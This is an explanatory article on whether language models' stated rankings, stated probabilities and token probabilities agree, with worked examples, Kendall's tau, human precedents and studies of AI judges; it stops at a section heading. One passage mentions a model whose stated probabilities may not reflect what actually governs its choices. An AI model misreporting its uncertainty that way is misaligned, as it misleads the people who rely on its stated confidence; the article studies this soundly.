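# Do language models' rankings agree with the probabilities they state?

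## Three ways to ask a model what it believes, and when they contradict

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People ask these models about uncertain matters, such as which of four candidates will win an election, which diagnosis fits a patient, or whether the model's last answer is right. A useful reply conveys a degree of belief, meaning how likely each possibility is. A readout is any procedure that extracts a degree of belief from a model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) notes that philosophers dispute whether language models have degrees of belief at all. Researchers can compare readouts without settling that dispute.

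Most research uses three measures of what a model believes. A stated ranking is an order of likelihood that the model gives in words. A verbalized probability is a number that the model writes as text, such as "70%". A token probability is the probability that the model's output layer assigns to a particular token (a word or word piece) coming next. These measures can disagree. For example, a model may rank one candidate as the most likely winner but give another a higher percentage. Consistency checks, which compare a model's answers with one another, are attractive because they can detect such contradictions without needing the correct answer.

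### How researchers obtain each answer

The simplest way to get a ranking is to put all the options in one prompt. Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, gave two chatbots eight descriptions of a fictional woman and told them to order the list by the probability that each description fitted her. The alternative is to build the ranking from choices between two options. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed a model two questions along with its own answers to both and asked, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" They compared every question with several others drawn at random, then scored the questions from the results using rating methods from chess and similar games. In one such method, the Bradley-Terry model, each question i has a strength s(i), the probability that i beats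 j is s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)), and the strengths are those that best fit the recorded choices. Pairwise choices need some step like this because they can form a cycle, with question 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, which the format of a full list rules out.

To get a verbalized probability, the researcher asks the model to state one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a standard prompt that tells the model to give its best guess, followed by a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess is to be right. This works on any chatbot, whereas most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives that limitation as the reason for the interest in stated probabilities.

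The confidences that models state tend to be coarse. Shrivastava and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of the examples across twelve datasets. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. This bunching on a few values, usually near certainty, is called saturation. Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) collected it with three prompt templates, including one that asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and concluded that it varies too much with the format to count as a stable property of the model.

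Before generating each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a question has options lettered A to D, a researcher can read off the token probabilities of the four letters and divide each by their sum, so that they add up to one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this with "Yes" and "No" for models that answer directly, and uses verbalized probabilities for models that reason at length first. A free-text answer usually takes several tokens. Kim and Kang score it by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score lower just because it is longer.

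There are two reasons to be cautious about treating the token probability as the model's "real" belief and the other two as reports of it. The first is that an answer has no single token probability, because the value depends on all the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

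The other reason is that a token probability describes which words come next, and the same proposition can be expressed in different words. A model could be certain which city a question asks for and still split its probability between "NYC" and "New York City". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) defines one distribution for the answers a model generates and another for its credence that each answer is correct, and treats the equality of the two as an explicit assumption. Researchers who sample a model many times and take the share of matching answers as its confidence rely on the same assumption.

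### Counting the contradictions

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is true, and a researcher applies all three readouts to the same model. The researcher would do well to use a fresh conversation for each, so that one reply cannot influence the next. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, take this precaution when they collect a model's probabilities and its decisions. The results might look like this:

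| Option | Place in stated ranking | Verbalized probability | Normalized token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| B | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| D | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each column of probabilities adds up to one and is valid on its own, but the readouts contradict each other. An ordinal contradiction is a pair of options that two readouts put in opposite orders. The discordance rate is the share of compared pairs that are ordinal contradictions. Four options make six pairs. The ranking and the stated numbers contradict each other on one pair, because the ranking puts A above B and the numbers put B above A, so the discordance rate is 1/6, or 17%. The ranking and the token probabilities contradict each other on two pairs, because the token probabilities put C above both A and B, so the rate is 33%. The stated numbers and the token probabilities contradict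 each other on three pairs (A and B, A and C, and B and C), a rate of 50%, and agree only that D comes last.

Statisticians usually express the same count as Kendall's tau. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kendall tau metric*, defines it as

τ = (c − d) / (c + d),

where c is the number of concordant pairs (same order in both lists) and d the number of discordant ones. Identical orders give 1 and fully reversed orders give −1. In the example tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 for ranking against stated numbers, (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 for ranking against tokens, and 0 for stated numbers against tokens. When there are no ties, tau is just 1 minus twice the discordance rate. With four options it can take only seven values, so a single question tells very little and a study needs many of them.

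Ties need separate treatment. Had the model stated 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, the ranking would still put A over B while the numbers would give them no order at all. That pair is neither an agreement nor a contradiction. The discordance rate is then 0 of 6, with one tie reported alongside it. For tau there is an adjusted formula, which takes the tied pairs out of the denominator:

τ = (c − d) / ( √(N − T) · √(N − U) ),

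where N is the number of pairs and T and U count the pairs tied in the first and in the second list. Here that gives 5 / (√6 · √5), or about 0.91. If the model writes the same number for every option, the denominator becomes zero and tau has no value.

How ties are counted matters because saturation produces many of them. When half of all answers have a confidence of 0.9, about a quarter of randomly drawn pairs tie at that value. Counting those ties as agreement would overstate the model's consistency, while counting them as contradictions would penalize it for rounding. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a similar inconsistency for models that grade texts, between the scores they give and the choices they make, and treats a tie as a separate possible outcome of a comparison.

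### Order, calibration and coherence

Tau depends only on the order of the numbers, so it stays the same if they are all pushed towards certainty without changing their order. Suppose four unrelated events happen 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and a model states probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 for them. Every probability is too high, the last by fifty percentage points, but the order is correct, and a ranking from the same model could agree with the probabilities on every pair.

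A ranking only has to get the order right, whereas a set of probabilities must also have the right values. Getting the order wrong is therefore the worse failure. Engineers often correct overconfident probabilities by rescaling them, but an increasing rescaling cannot remove a contradiction in order, because it cannot change which of two probabilities is larger.

*IDEA* (2026), a framework that turns a model's verbal likelihoods into numbers, assumes only that the verbal answers keep the right order. It tested this on pairs of cases in which one case had every factor of the other and at least one more, checking whether the model rated the fuller case at least as likely on a seven-level scale. This held in 87.6% of 7,680 pairs, ranging from 80.8% with the small Qwen-3-4B to 94.2% with the larger Qwen-3-32B. Ties counted as correct and can easily occur on a seven-level scale, so the share of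 pairs in strictly the right order may well be lower.

Accuracy, calibration and coherence are easy to confuse. Accuracy is whether a model's final answer is right. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events turn out true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% are correct. A set of answers is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution, regardless of what actually happened.

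A model's probabilities can be coherent, accurate or calibrated, and none of these properties guarantees the others. A model that gives 0.9 to the losing candidate and 0.1 to the only rival is coherent but inaccurate. Matta and colleagues describe an estimator that is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. It assigns the model's overall accuracy to every answer, so if the model is right 60% of the time, every answer gets 0.6. Easy and hopeless questions therefore get the same confidence, and three rival answers to one question get a total of 1.8, which no probability distribution allows. They also point out that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model. If the set contains only questions the model got wrong, any confidence above zero is too high.

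The usual statistics differ in the same way. Expected calibration error uses the numbers themselves, since it sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, uses only their order. (The rise from 0.568 to 0.757 in Kim and Kang's experiment was in AUROC, so rescaling alone could not have caused it.) Both statistics require an answer key, whereas the discordance rate is computed without one and so cannot show which readout is closer to the truth. In the example above, only the token probabilities ranked C first, and the table doesn't show whether C is the right answer.

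Yamin and colleagues also distinguish between a decision maker who sincerely holds a badly calibrated belief and a model whose stated probabilities do not reflect whatever governs its choices. The second case could happen if later training distorted how the model talks about uncertainty. Checking calibration against more outcomes would not separate the two cases, but comparing the stated probability with another output of the same model might.

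### The human precedents

Psychologists found these problems in people decades ago. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old, outspoken former philosophy student who was deeply concerned with social justice, and asked subjects to rank eight statements about her by probability. One statement was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Across this problem and a similar one about a man named Bill, 88% of the rankings violated it.

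The two psychologists then asked the question in other ways. When they showed 142 students only the two statements, 85% chose the conjunction as more probable. They asked another 119 people to rate the statements' probability from 1 to 9. The average was 3.5 for the bank teller and 5.6 for the feminist bank teller, and 82% of people rated the conjunction higher. When they asked which statement people would rather bet on, with $10 to win, the share choosing the conjunction fell to 56%.

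The rankings and the ratings agreed well, and both put the two statements in the same impossible order. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judged how closely each statement resembled Linda, and the average probability ranks did correlate at 0.98 with the ranks for resemblance. Two readouts can agree because both depend on the same misleading cue, so a discordance rate of zero does not show that the underlying beliefs are coherent.

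The puzzle is now too famous to test a chatbot with its original wording. In Peruchini and Teixeira's 2024 tests, ChatGPT-3.5 got the two-statement version right 98.5% of the time, but only 42.6% of the time when they rewrote it around a new character called Mary.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that two ways of asking people what they prefer can give contradictory answers. The study measured preferences, not probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to both. In one pair of bets, the safer bet offered a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, and the riskier one offered a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. Their expected values are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The subjects, 173 male undergraduates, first chose between the bets in each pair, and about an hour later named the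 lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers come from one underlying value, the chosen bet should get the higher price. But 127 of the 173 set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

The explanation was that people use different information in the two tasks. When pricing a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little, but they have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this. The relative size of the possible losses correlated with people's choices (0.82) but did not affect the difference between their prices for the two bets. The relative size of the wins correlated with prices (0.55) but not with choices (−0.03). In a third experiment the subjects played for real money, and the experimenter afterwards pressed eleven of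 them to remove the inconsistency. Two refused to change anything, even after seeing how someone could exploit their answers to take unlimited points from them. One subject said he had been using two different models.

### What a contradiction refutes

A model that ranks A over B but states a higher probability for B may still have a real belief about them. Matta and colleagues, writing about answers that break the laws of probability, say that a violation "refutes the conjunction of two hypotheses", that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the estimator reflects them faithfully. Here there are two estimators, the ranking and the stated probability. If the model has one coherent belief and both estimators reflect it faithfully, the two orders must match. A mismatch means that at least one of these three assumptions is false, but it isn't enough to identify which.

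The conflict between the model's ranking and its stated probabilities for A and B in the table has several possible explanations. The model may believe A is likelier but state its probabilities badly, or it may believe B is likelier but list the two in some habitual order. It may also have no single belief about which is likelier, because each prompt triggers a separate computation, as choosing and pricing seem to have done for the gamblers of 1971.

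To tell whether incoherence comes from a model's beliefs or from the measurement, Matta and colleagues check whether a readout gives the same result when the question is paraphrased. If it does, and its answers still break the laws of probability, they attribute the incoherence to the beliefs. This is sensible, but a readout with saturated scores can pass the check even if it measures beliefs poorly. In their experiments, the verbalized scores changed by only 0.025 on average under paraphrase, mainly because nearly all of them were already at the extremes of the scale.

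Contradictions can also come from repeat noise, the variation in a model's answers when it is asked an identical question again. A noisy answer is technically an unfaithful report too, but the error is random and averages out over many repeats. Models differ greatly in how noisy they are. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used models to simulate survey respondents, ran the same prompts ten times, and measured reliability on a scale where 1 means identical answers every time. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one survey item, while Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.97 on both items tested. These were survey answers, not probabilities, so the figures show only how wide the range can be. Switching off random sampling does not fully remove the noise. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that token probabilities read through OpenAI's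 interface varied between runs of the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output repeatable.

Noise mostly affects the order of options that are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) examined models that choose between two texts and found that they were inconsistent mainly on close pairs. In the table, the stated probabilities for A and B are 0.35 and 0.40, so a second run could easily swap their order. Noise is less likely to explain C's position, because C has 0.15 in one column and 0.40 in another.

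Lichtenstein and Slovic faced the same objection and devised a test for it. Suppose that each person has one true preference, that a share p truly prefer the safe bet in both tasks, and that people sometimes slip, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The observed frequencies then determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. In the three experiments it came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The closest possible case is p = 0.5, where slips should produce reversals equally often in both directions. In the first experiment, however, 42.5% of responses combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. Repeated trials also suggested that the reversals were not just slips. They reported one student who chose the safe bet all three times he saw the pair, but always priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against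 400 each time for the safe bet.

The same two checks apply to a language model. A researcher can estimate how much disagreement noise alone produces by asking for the ranking several times and counting how often the rankings conflict, then doing the same for the stated numbers. Contradictions between the rankings and the stated numbers are evidence against the joint assumption only to the extent that they exceed that level or lean consistently in one direction.

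## Ranked guesses with probabilities in one reply

The easiest way to get both a ranking and probabilities from a model is to ask for them together. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual prompt for this. The model writes its most likely guess on a line marked G1 and the probability that it is correct on a line marked P1, then does the same for its second most likely guess (G2 and P2), and so on for k guesses. The order of the guesses is a stated ranking, and the P lines are verbalized probabilities for the same answers.

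If no two guesses can both be right, a coherent reply meets two conditions:

P1 ≥ P2 ≥ … ≥ Pk and P1 + P2 + … + Pk ≤ 1.

The total can be less than 1 because the right answer may not be on the list. Suppose the question is what year an actor was born, and a model gives three guesses. Its reply might look like any of these:

| Reply | P1 | P2 | P3 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Meets both conditions |
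| Second | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Order contradicts the ranking |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.30 | Total too high, with one tie |

The guesses' probabilities can add up to more than 1 without contradiction if more than one guess can be correct. For example, "Paris" and "France" can both be correct answers to a question about where something happened, so a researcher has to rule out such pairs before counting totals above 1 as violations.

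Tian and colleagues were trying to improve calibration, not test consistency. They took the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. In the second reply above, that would be G2, even though the model called G1 its most likely guess. Because this rule ignores the model's ranking, the results don't show when the ranking and the probabilities conflict. Tian and colleagues did not report how often the two orders differed or how often the probabilities in a reply added up to more than 1.

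### How well the numbers fit together

*Hearsay or Fact?* reports more recent measurements from a related format. Models were given a short description of a scene and asked for five estimates of the probability that a statement about it was true. The prompt also told them to give each estimate a weight for how likely they thought it was, and to make the weights sum to 1. These weights correspond to P1 to Pk, but they apply to five estimates of one probability rather than five answers to a question.

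A follow-up by the same author, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The model read about Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and judged how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted average is 1.925%. When asked for a single number in another conversation, the model said 2%.

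In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the weights summed to between 0.95 and 1.05 in every reply from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. They fell within that range in 93–94% of replies from the small Qwen3-8B, but in only 22–29% from the older OLMo-2-7B. The totals depended partly on the instruction. When the researcher told the smaller OpenAI models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini that the weights need not sum to 1, the share of replies within the range fell from 100% to 89.3% and 81.3%, respectively.

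Weights that sum to 1 can still be arbitrary. To test whether they were informative, the study added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely and measured how far the model's probability moved in the right direction. If the weights are informative, the estimate with the highest weight should follow the evidence better than a plain average of all five. For Qwen3-8B, the top-weighted estimate moved 14.0 percentage points, the weighted average 10.7 and the plain average 8.3. The same order held in 14 of the 15 model setups, although the gaps were sometimes small and the analysis was devised only after the results were known. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, whose weights rarely summed to 1.

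A model can also do well on one of these properties and poorly on the other. When GPT-4o-mini had to give its weighted estimates as data with no prose, the weights summed correctly in 99.3% of replies. But its probabilities moved only 6.7 points in the right direction on average, compared with 21.6 when it gave a single number.

The November follow-up comes closest to measuring how often models violate a requested order. Jhang told five models to give one estimate first and then five weighted estimates in an order that never decreased. They followed the order in 329 of 350 replies (94.0%), or 324 on a stricter count that required all five estimates. The estimates were ordered by size, not likelihood, so the result shows only that models can usually write numbers in a requested order. The descending order required by the G1, P1 format is presumably no harder.

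Asking for weights also changed the estimates. Jhang gave four models probability problems with known answers. Their average error was 5.05 percentage points when they gave one number, 7.75 when they gave five estimates, and 10.51 when they gave five estimates with weights. Averaging the estimates with the weights rather than without them changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the added error came from asking for the weights, not from using them. A model may therefore state a different probability in a combined reply than it would if asked for the probability alone.

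### Requiring a full distribution

*Hearsay or Fact?* cites earlier work in which the confidences models gave to rival answers often summed to more than 1. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, give an example of two guesses whose probabilities total 110%. To fix this, they make the model list every possible answer and assign probabilities that sum to 1. For open-ended questions, they add a "None of the above" option to hold the remaining probability.

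They compared this with a single stated confidence and with two guesses, each with its own probability. They also tried removing the rule about the total, and then dividing the resulting numbers by their sum. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Prompt | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a probability | 0.425 | 0.263 |
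| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.393 | 0.178 |
| All answers, total must be 1 | 0.202 | 0.136 |
| All answers, no rule about the total | 0.391 | 0.223 |
| The same numbers, rescaled afterwards | 0.145 | 0.109 |

Listing all the answers helped the smaller model little unless the probabilities were also made to sum to 1. Dividing each probability by the total worked even better than instructing the model to make them sum to 1. The models were overconfident, and division lowers a probability only when the total is above 1, so the raw totals must often have been above 1.

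Dividing the probabilities by their total gives a valid distribution for each question, but it doesn't guarantee that confidence is comparable between questions. It keeps the order of answers to the same question but can change the order of answers to different questions, because their totals differ. This rescaling therefore affected AUROC, which depends only on order. For GPT-4.1, it raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750 on the multiple-choice questions but lowered it from 0.733 to 0.674 on the open-ended ones.

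The full distribution also did badly on hard mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% with a single confidence to 67.0% with a distribution, and AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model working through a proof or calculation usually reaches one answer and has no real alternatives. If so, the model gives second and third guesses only because the prompt requires them, and their probabilities are weak evidence of what it believed.

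### Why agreement within one reply is weak evidence

When the model writes P2, its context already contains P1 and the instruction that G2 should be the second most likely guess. To get the order right, it only has to write a number smaller than P1, which it can do without estimating how likely G2 is.

Some models copy numbers from earlier in the same reply. *Hearsay or Fact?* detected signs that GPT-4.1-mini had drafted its estimates in prose and then copied them into the final lines in 114 of 150 replies, compared with only 13 of 150 for GPT-4o-mini. By the final lines, almost no uncertainty remained about which number the model would write. Copying numbers from a draft is not quite the same as deriving them from a ranking, but both are possible because later text in a reply can depend on earlier text.

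When a model ranks its guesses and gives their probabilities in one reply, a correct order is only weak evidence that it has real degrees of belief. Suppose a model with such beliefs gets the order right 98% of the time, and a model that just writes descending numbers gets it right 94% of the time. A correct order is then only roughly 1.04 times as likely from the first model as from the second. A match would be stronger evidence if the model ranked four options in one conversation and gave their probabilities in another. A model with no settled view would produce the same order twice by chance once in 24 times. If a model with a stable belief did so even half the time, a match would be 12 times as likely from the model with the belief.

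The chance figure assumes that no bias in the model, such as a tendency to favour the option listed first, would produce the same order in both conversations. Shuffling the options controls for that particular bias. If the probabilities are requested in a second turn of the same conversation, as in one version of Tian and colleagues' prompt, the guesses can still influence them because they remain in the model's context.

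Training can weaken the evidence further. In some of their experiments, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, and gave the lowest score, −1, to any reply whose probabilities did not sum to 1. This teaches the model to produce valid totals whether or not the probabilities match its confidence in each answer.

### What changes when the questions are separate

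Jhang tested the difference directly using 20 character sketches like Tomasz's. Each came with four statements, including an unlikely one, B, and the conjunction "B and A", which cannot be more probable than B. The models gave all four probabilities either in one reply or in four separate conversations. The probability of "B and A" minus that of B was higher in separate conversations, by 2.46 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.30 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about 3.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at both of its reasoning settings.

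So the answers fitted the rule somewhat better when the model wrote them together. The effect was smaller than the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of interest. It is also an average, so it doesn't measure how often the answers broke the rule. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at its higher setting, the conjunction received a lower average probability than B even in separate conversations. The joint prompt also puts the related statements side by side, as well as the numbers, so the models may have noticed the rule instead of copying.

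Much larger inconsistencies appear when a model rates rival answers one at a time. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and judge separately whether each was correct. They measured confidence in this test as the normalized token probability of "Yes" against "No", not as a probability the model stated. Because the model judged each answer separately, the ten confidences for a question could add up to anything from 0 to 10. The total exceeded 1 for a substantial share of the questions the model answered correctly, and both its mean and its median were higher for the questions the model got wrong.

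Their explanation is that a model becomes more willing to accept a claim it knows little about just because the claim is in the prompt. A model that has never heard of an actor might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. They correct for this by dividing the confidence in the main answer by the total:

corrected confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) · u(c) · d(c)).

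Here f(c₀) is the raw confidence in the main answer, and the sum runs over the alternatives c. The weight u(c) is lower for an alternative that repeats another one, and d(c) is lower for one that does not contradict the main answer. The full method averages the corrected confidence with how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. It lowered calibration error by an average of 0.077 on the trivia questions and 0.092 on a harder set, compared with the best competing method. Correcting for the excess in the total, which can be found without an answer key, made the confidence more accurate.

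The candidate that Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most likely to be correct on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. Neither measure is a stated ranking, but the comparison shows how much disagreement could go unseen when a model gives its ranking and probabilities in one reply.

Using separate conversations adds noise, however, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When *Hearsay or Fact?* asked for a single probability twice with an identical prompt, the two answers differed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 for Qwen3-8B.

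No preprint posted since June 2025 seems to have had a language model rank a full set of events in one conversation and state their probabilities in another. The questionnaires in *What I Disbelieve* (2026) are close to this design, but they appear to be for people. Respondents grade how surprising each outcome would be, from 0 for not surprising to infinity for impossible, and then show the outcomes' probabilities by dividing 100 squares among them. In one example about languages, French had a grade of 0, English 5 and all the others 100, and the probabilities in the grid followed the same order. But the grid form seems to display the respondent's earlier grades, so a person can copy the order from them as easily as a model can.

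Among studies of language models, Smolin and Wilder come closest to testing this. They compare one stated probability with a latent belief, a number inferred from many of the model's answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief. Because both numbers describe the same event, the comparison doesn't show whether a separately stated ranking of several events would agree with their probabilities.

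## Comparing two answers against scoring each one

A researcher can ask a model to compare two items in one conversation and to score each item in another, so that the model can't copy one answer from the other. Since 2025, researchers have done this with a model's own answers to exam questions, texts that the model grades, and flights and rooms that it prices. Only the scores for exam answers are stated probabilities, but in every case the item with the higher score should also win the comparison.

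### Confidence from comparisons

Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that a model might be able to say which of two answers it trusts more even if it can't tell 85% confidence from 90%. They tested five leading models of 2024 on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets. Each model first answered every question and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. It was then shown pairs of questions with its answers and chose the answer it was more confident in, with up to 15 comparisons for each question.

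Rating methods turn these choices into scores. Most studies write the Bradley-Terry strength s(i) as e^θ(i), so that the odds depend only on the gap between two θ values:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(i) − θ(j))).

A question three times as strong as another should win 75% of their comparisons. The researchers added a small penalty for extreme values when they fitted the strengths.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after each comparison. Every question starts with 1,000 points. When question w beats question l, the method first works out how likely that result was,

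P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S(l) − S(w)) / K)),

where S is the current rating and K is a constant that sets how far ratings can move. It then moves K(1 − P) points from l to w. If the ratings were equal, w gains half of K. If w was already K points ahead, its win was 91% likely and earns it only 0.09K.

The researchers rescaled the final scores to run from 0 to 1, so only their order is informative. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. To test the order, they measured the model's accuracy on its most confident answers at every possible cut-off and averaged the results. They compared this average, called the AUC, with the AUCs from directly stated confidences and from self-consistency, which samples up to 15 answers with confidences and combines them. The table shows the gains from comparisons, in percentage points.

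| Model | Gain over direct scores | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

More than half of the total gain over self-consistency came from Llama. Without it, the average gain would be about 0.9 points. The figures use whichever rating method worked best for each model, although the methods differed little. When GPT-4o was shown only the two questions, without the answers, and judged which was harder, its AUC fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% from direct scores.

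These results show which readout is more useful for spotting wrong answers, but not how often the two contradict each other. Both answers in each comparison already had stated confidences, so the researchers could have calculated that rate, but they did not report it.

Comparisons can be more useful than scores without contradicting them. Suppose a model gives three answers confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and in comparisons it ranks the first above the second and both above the third. The comparisons are consistent with the scores, but they also separate the two answers tied at 0.9. Saturation makes such ties common. GPT-4, for example, gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of all examples. Shrivastava and colleagues broke ties between direct scores at random when they calculated the AUC, so any real information in the comparisons about tied answers would have raised the AUC. The averages don't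 show how much of the gain came from breaking ties and how much from correcting wrong orders.

### When the score and the choice conflict

*TrustJudge* does count conflicts, but for quality scores. Developers often use one model as a judge of other models' responses, either by having it grade each response or by having it pick the better of two. *TrustJudge* compared these two methods on 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from two chatbot benchmarks. Let S(x) be the grade of response x on a five-point scale, and let C be 1 if the judge prefers x to y, −1 if it prefers y, and 0 for a tie. The grades and the choice conflict if

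S(x) > S(y) and C ≤ 0, or S(x) < S(y) and C ≥ 0, or S(x) = S(y) and C ≠ 0.

This definition is broader than an ordinal contradiction because it includes pairs that tie on only one of the two measures. Grading both responses 4 and then preferring one counts as much as preferring a response graded 2 to one graded 4. The judge also compared each pair in both orders, and *TrustJudge* recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. A judge that always chose the first response would have every pair recorded as a tie, which would conflict with its own grades wherever they were unequal.

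| Judge | Conflicts with plain grades | Conflicts after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% |

The fix has the judge grade on a 100-point scale and replaces the single grade with an average of all possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities. It then converts the average back to the original scale. Averaging helps because it can break ties. Suppose a judge's most likely grade for each of two responses is 4, with a probability of 60%. For one response the remaining 40% is on 5, and for the other it is on 3. The single grades tie at 4, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. For Llama-3.1-70B, averaging alone lowered the conflict rate to 17.08%, and the 100-point scale alone lowered it to 17.94%.

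Many of the original conflicts were probably ties rather than reversals, because the repair works largely by separating tied grades. *TrustJudge* gives only the combined rate, so the share of reversals is unknown. The test set also had equal numbers of responses at every grade, which is unlikely in ordinary use.

Quality scores don't have to obey the laws of probability, and quality has several aspects. A judge might score responses mainly on accuracy but choose between two accurate ones on style, so it could choose the response it scored lower. This would resemble the 1971 results in which people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. It would show that scoring and comparing measure somewhat different things, but not that the judge holds contradictory beliefs about any fact.

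### What a tied score hides

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether a model can distinguish responses that it scores equally by comparing them directly. For 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100 and, in another prompt, chose between the two or declared a tie. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while the direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, so a finer scale doesn't by itself prevent ties.

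Each response also had a reference score to check the choices against. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score but the reference scores differed. GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its choices matched the reference 78.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore tell the responses apart in most of the ties.

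The model may have already ranked the responses in this order and lost the distinction when it rounded to a score, or it may have ranked them only when it saw them side by side. A smaller test gives some support to the rounding explanation. Landesberg had the judge score four responses to each of 500 prompts five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, so averaging recovered distinctions missing from a single score. But accuracy in picking the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which suggests that seeing the responses together also helps.

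Scoring responses separately sometimes worked better than comparing them directly. Landesberg also had models choose the best of four responses by comparing all six pairs, and measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the model achieved. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5's was 79.8% and 68.6%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are a reason not to assume the comparison is correct whenever it conflicts with a score.

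### How far the comparison can be trusted

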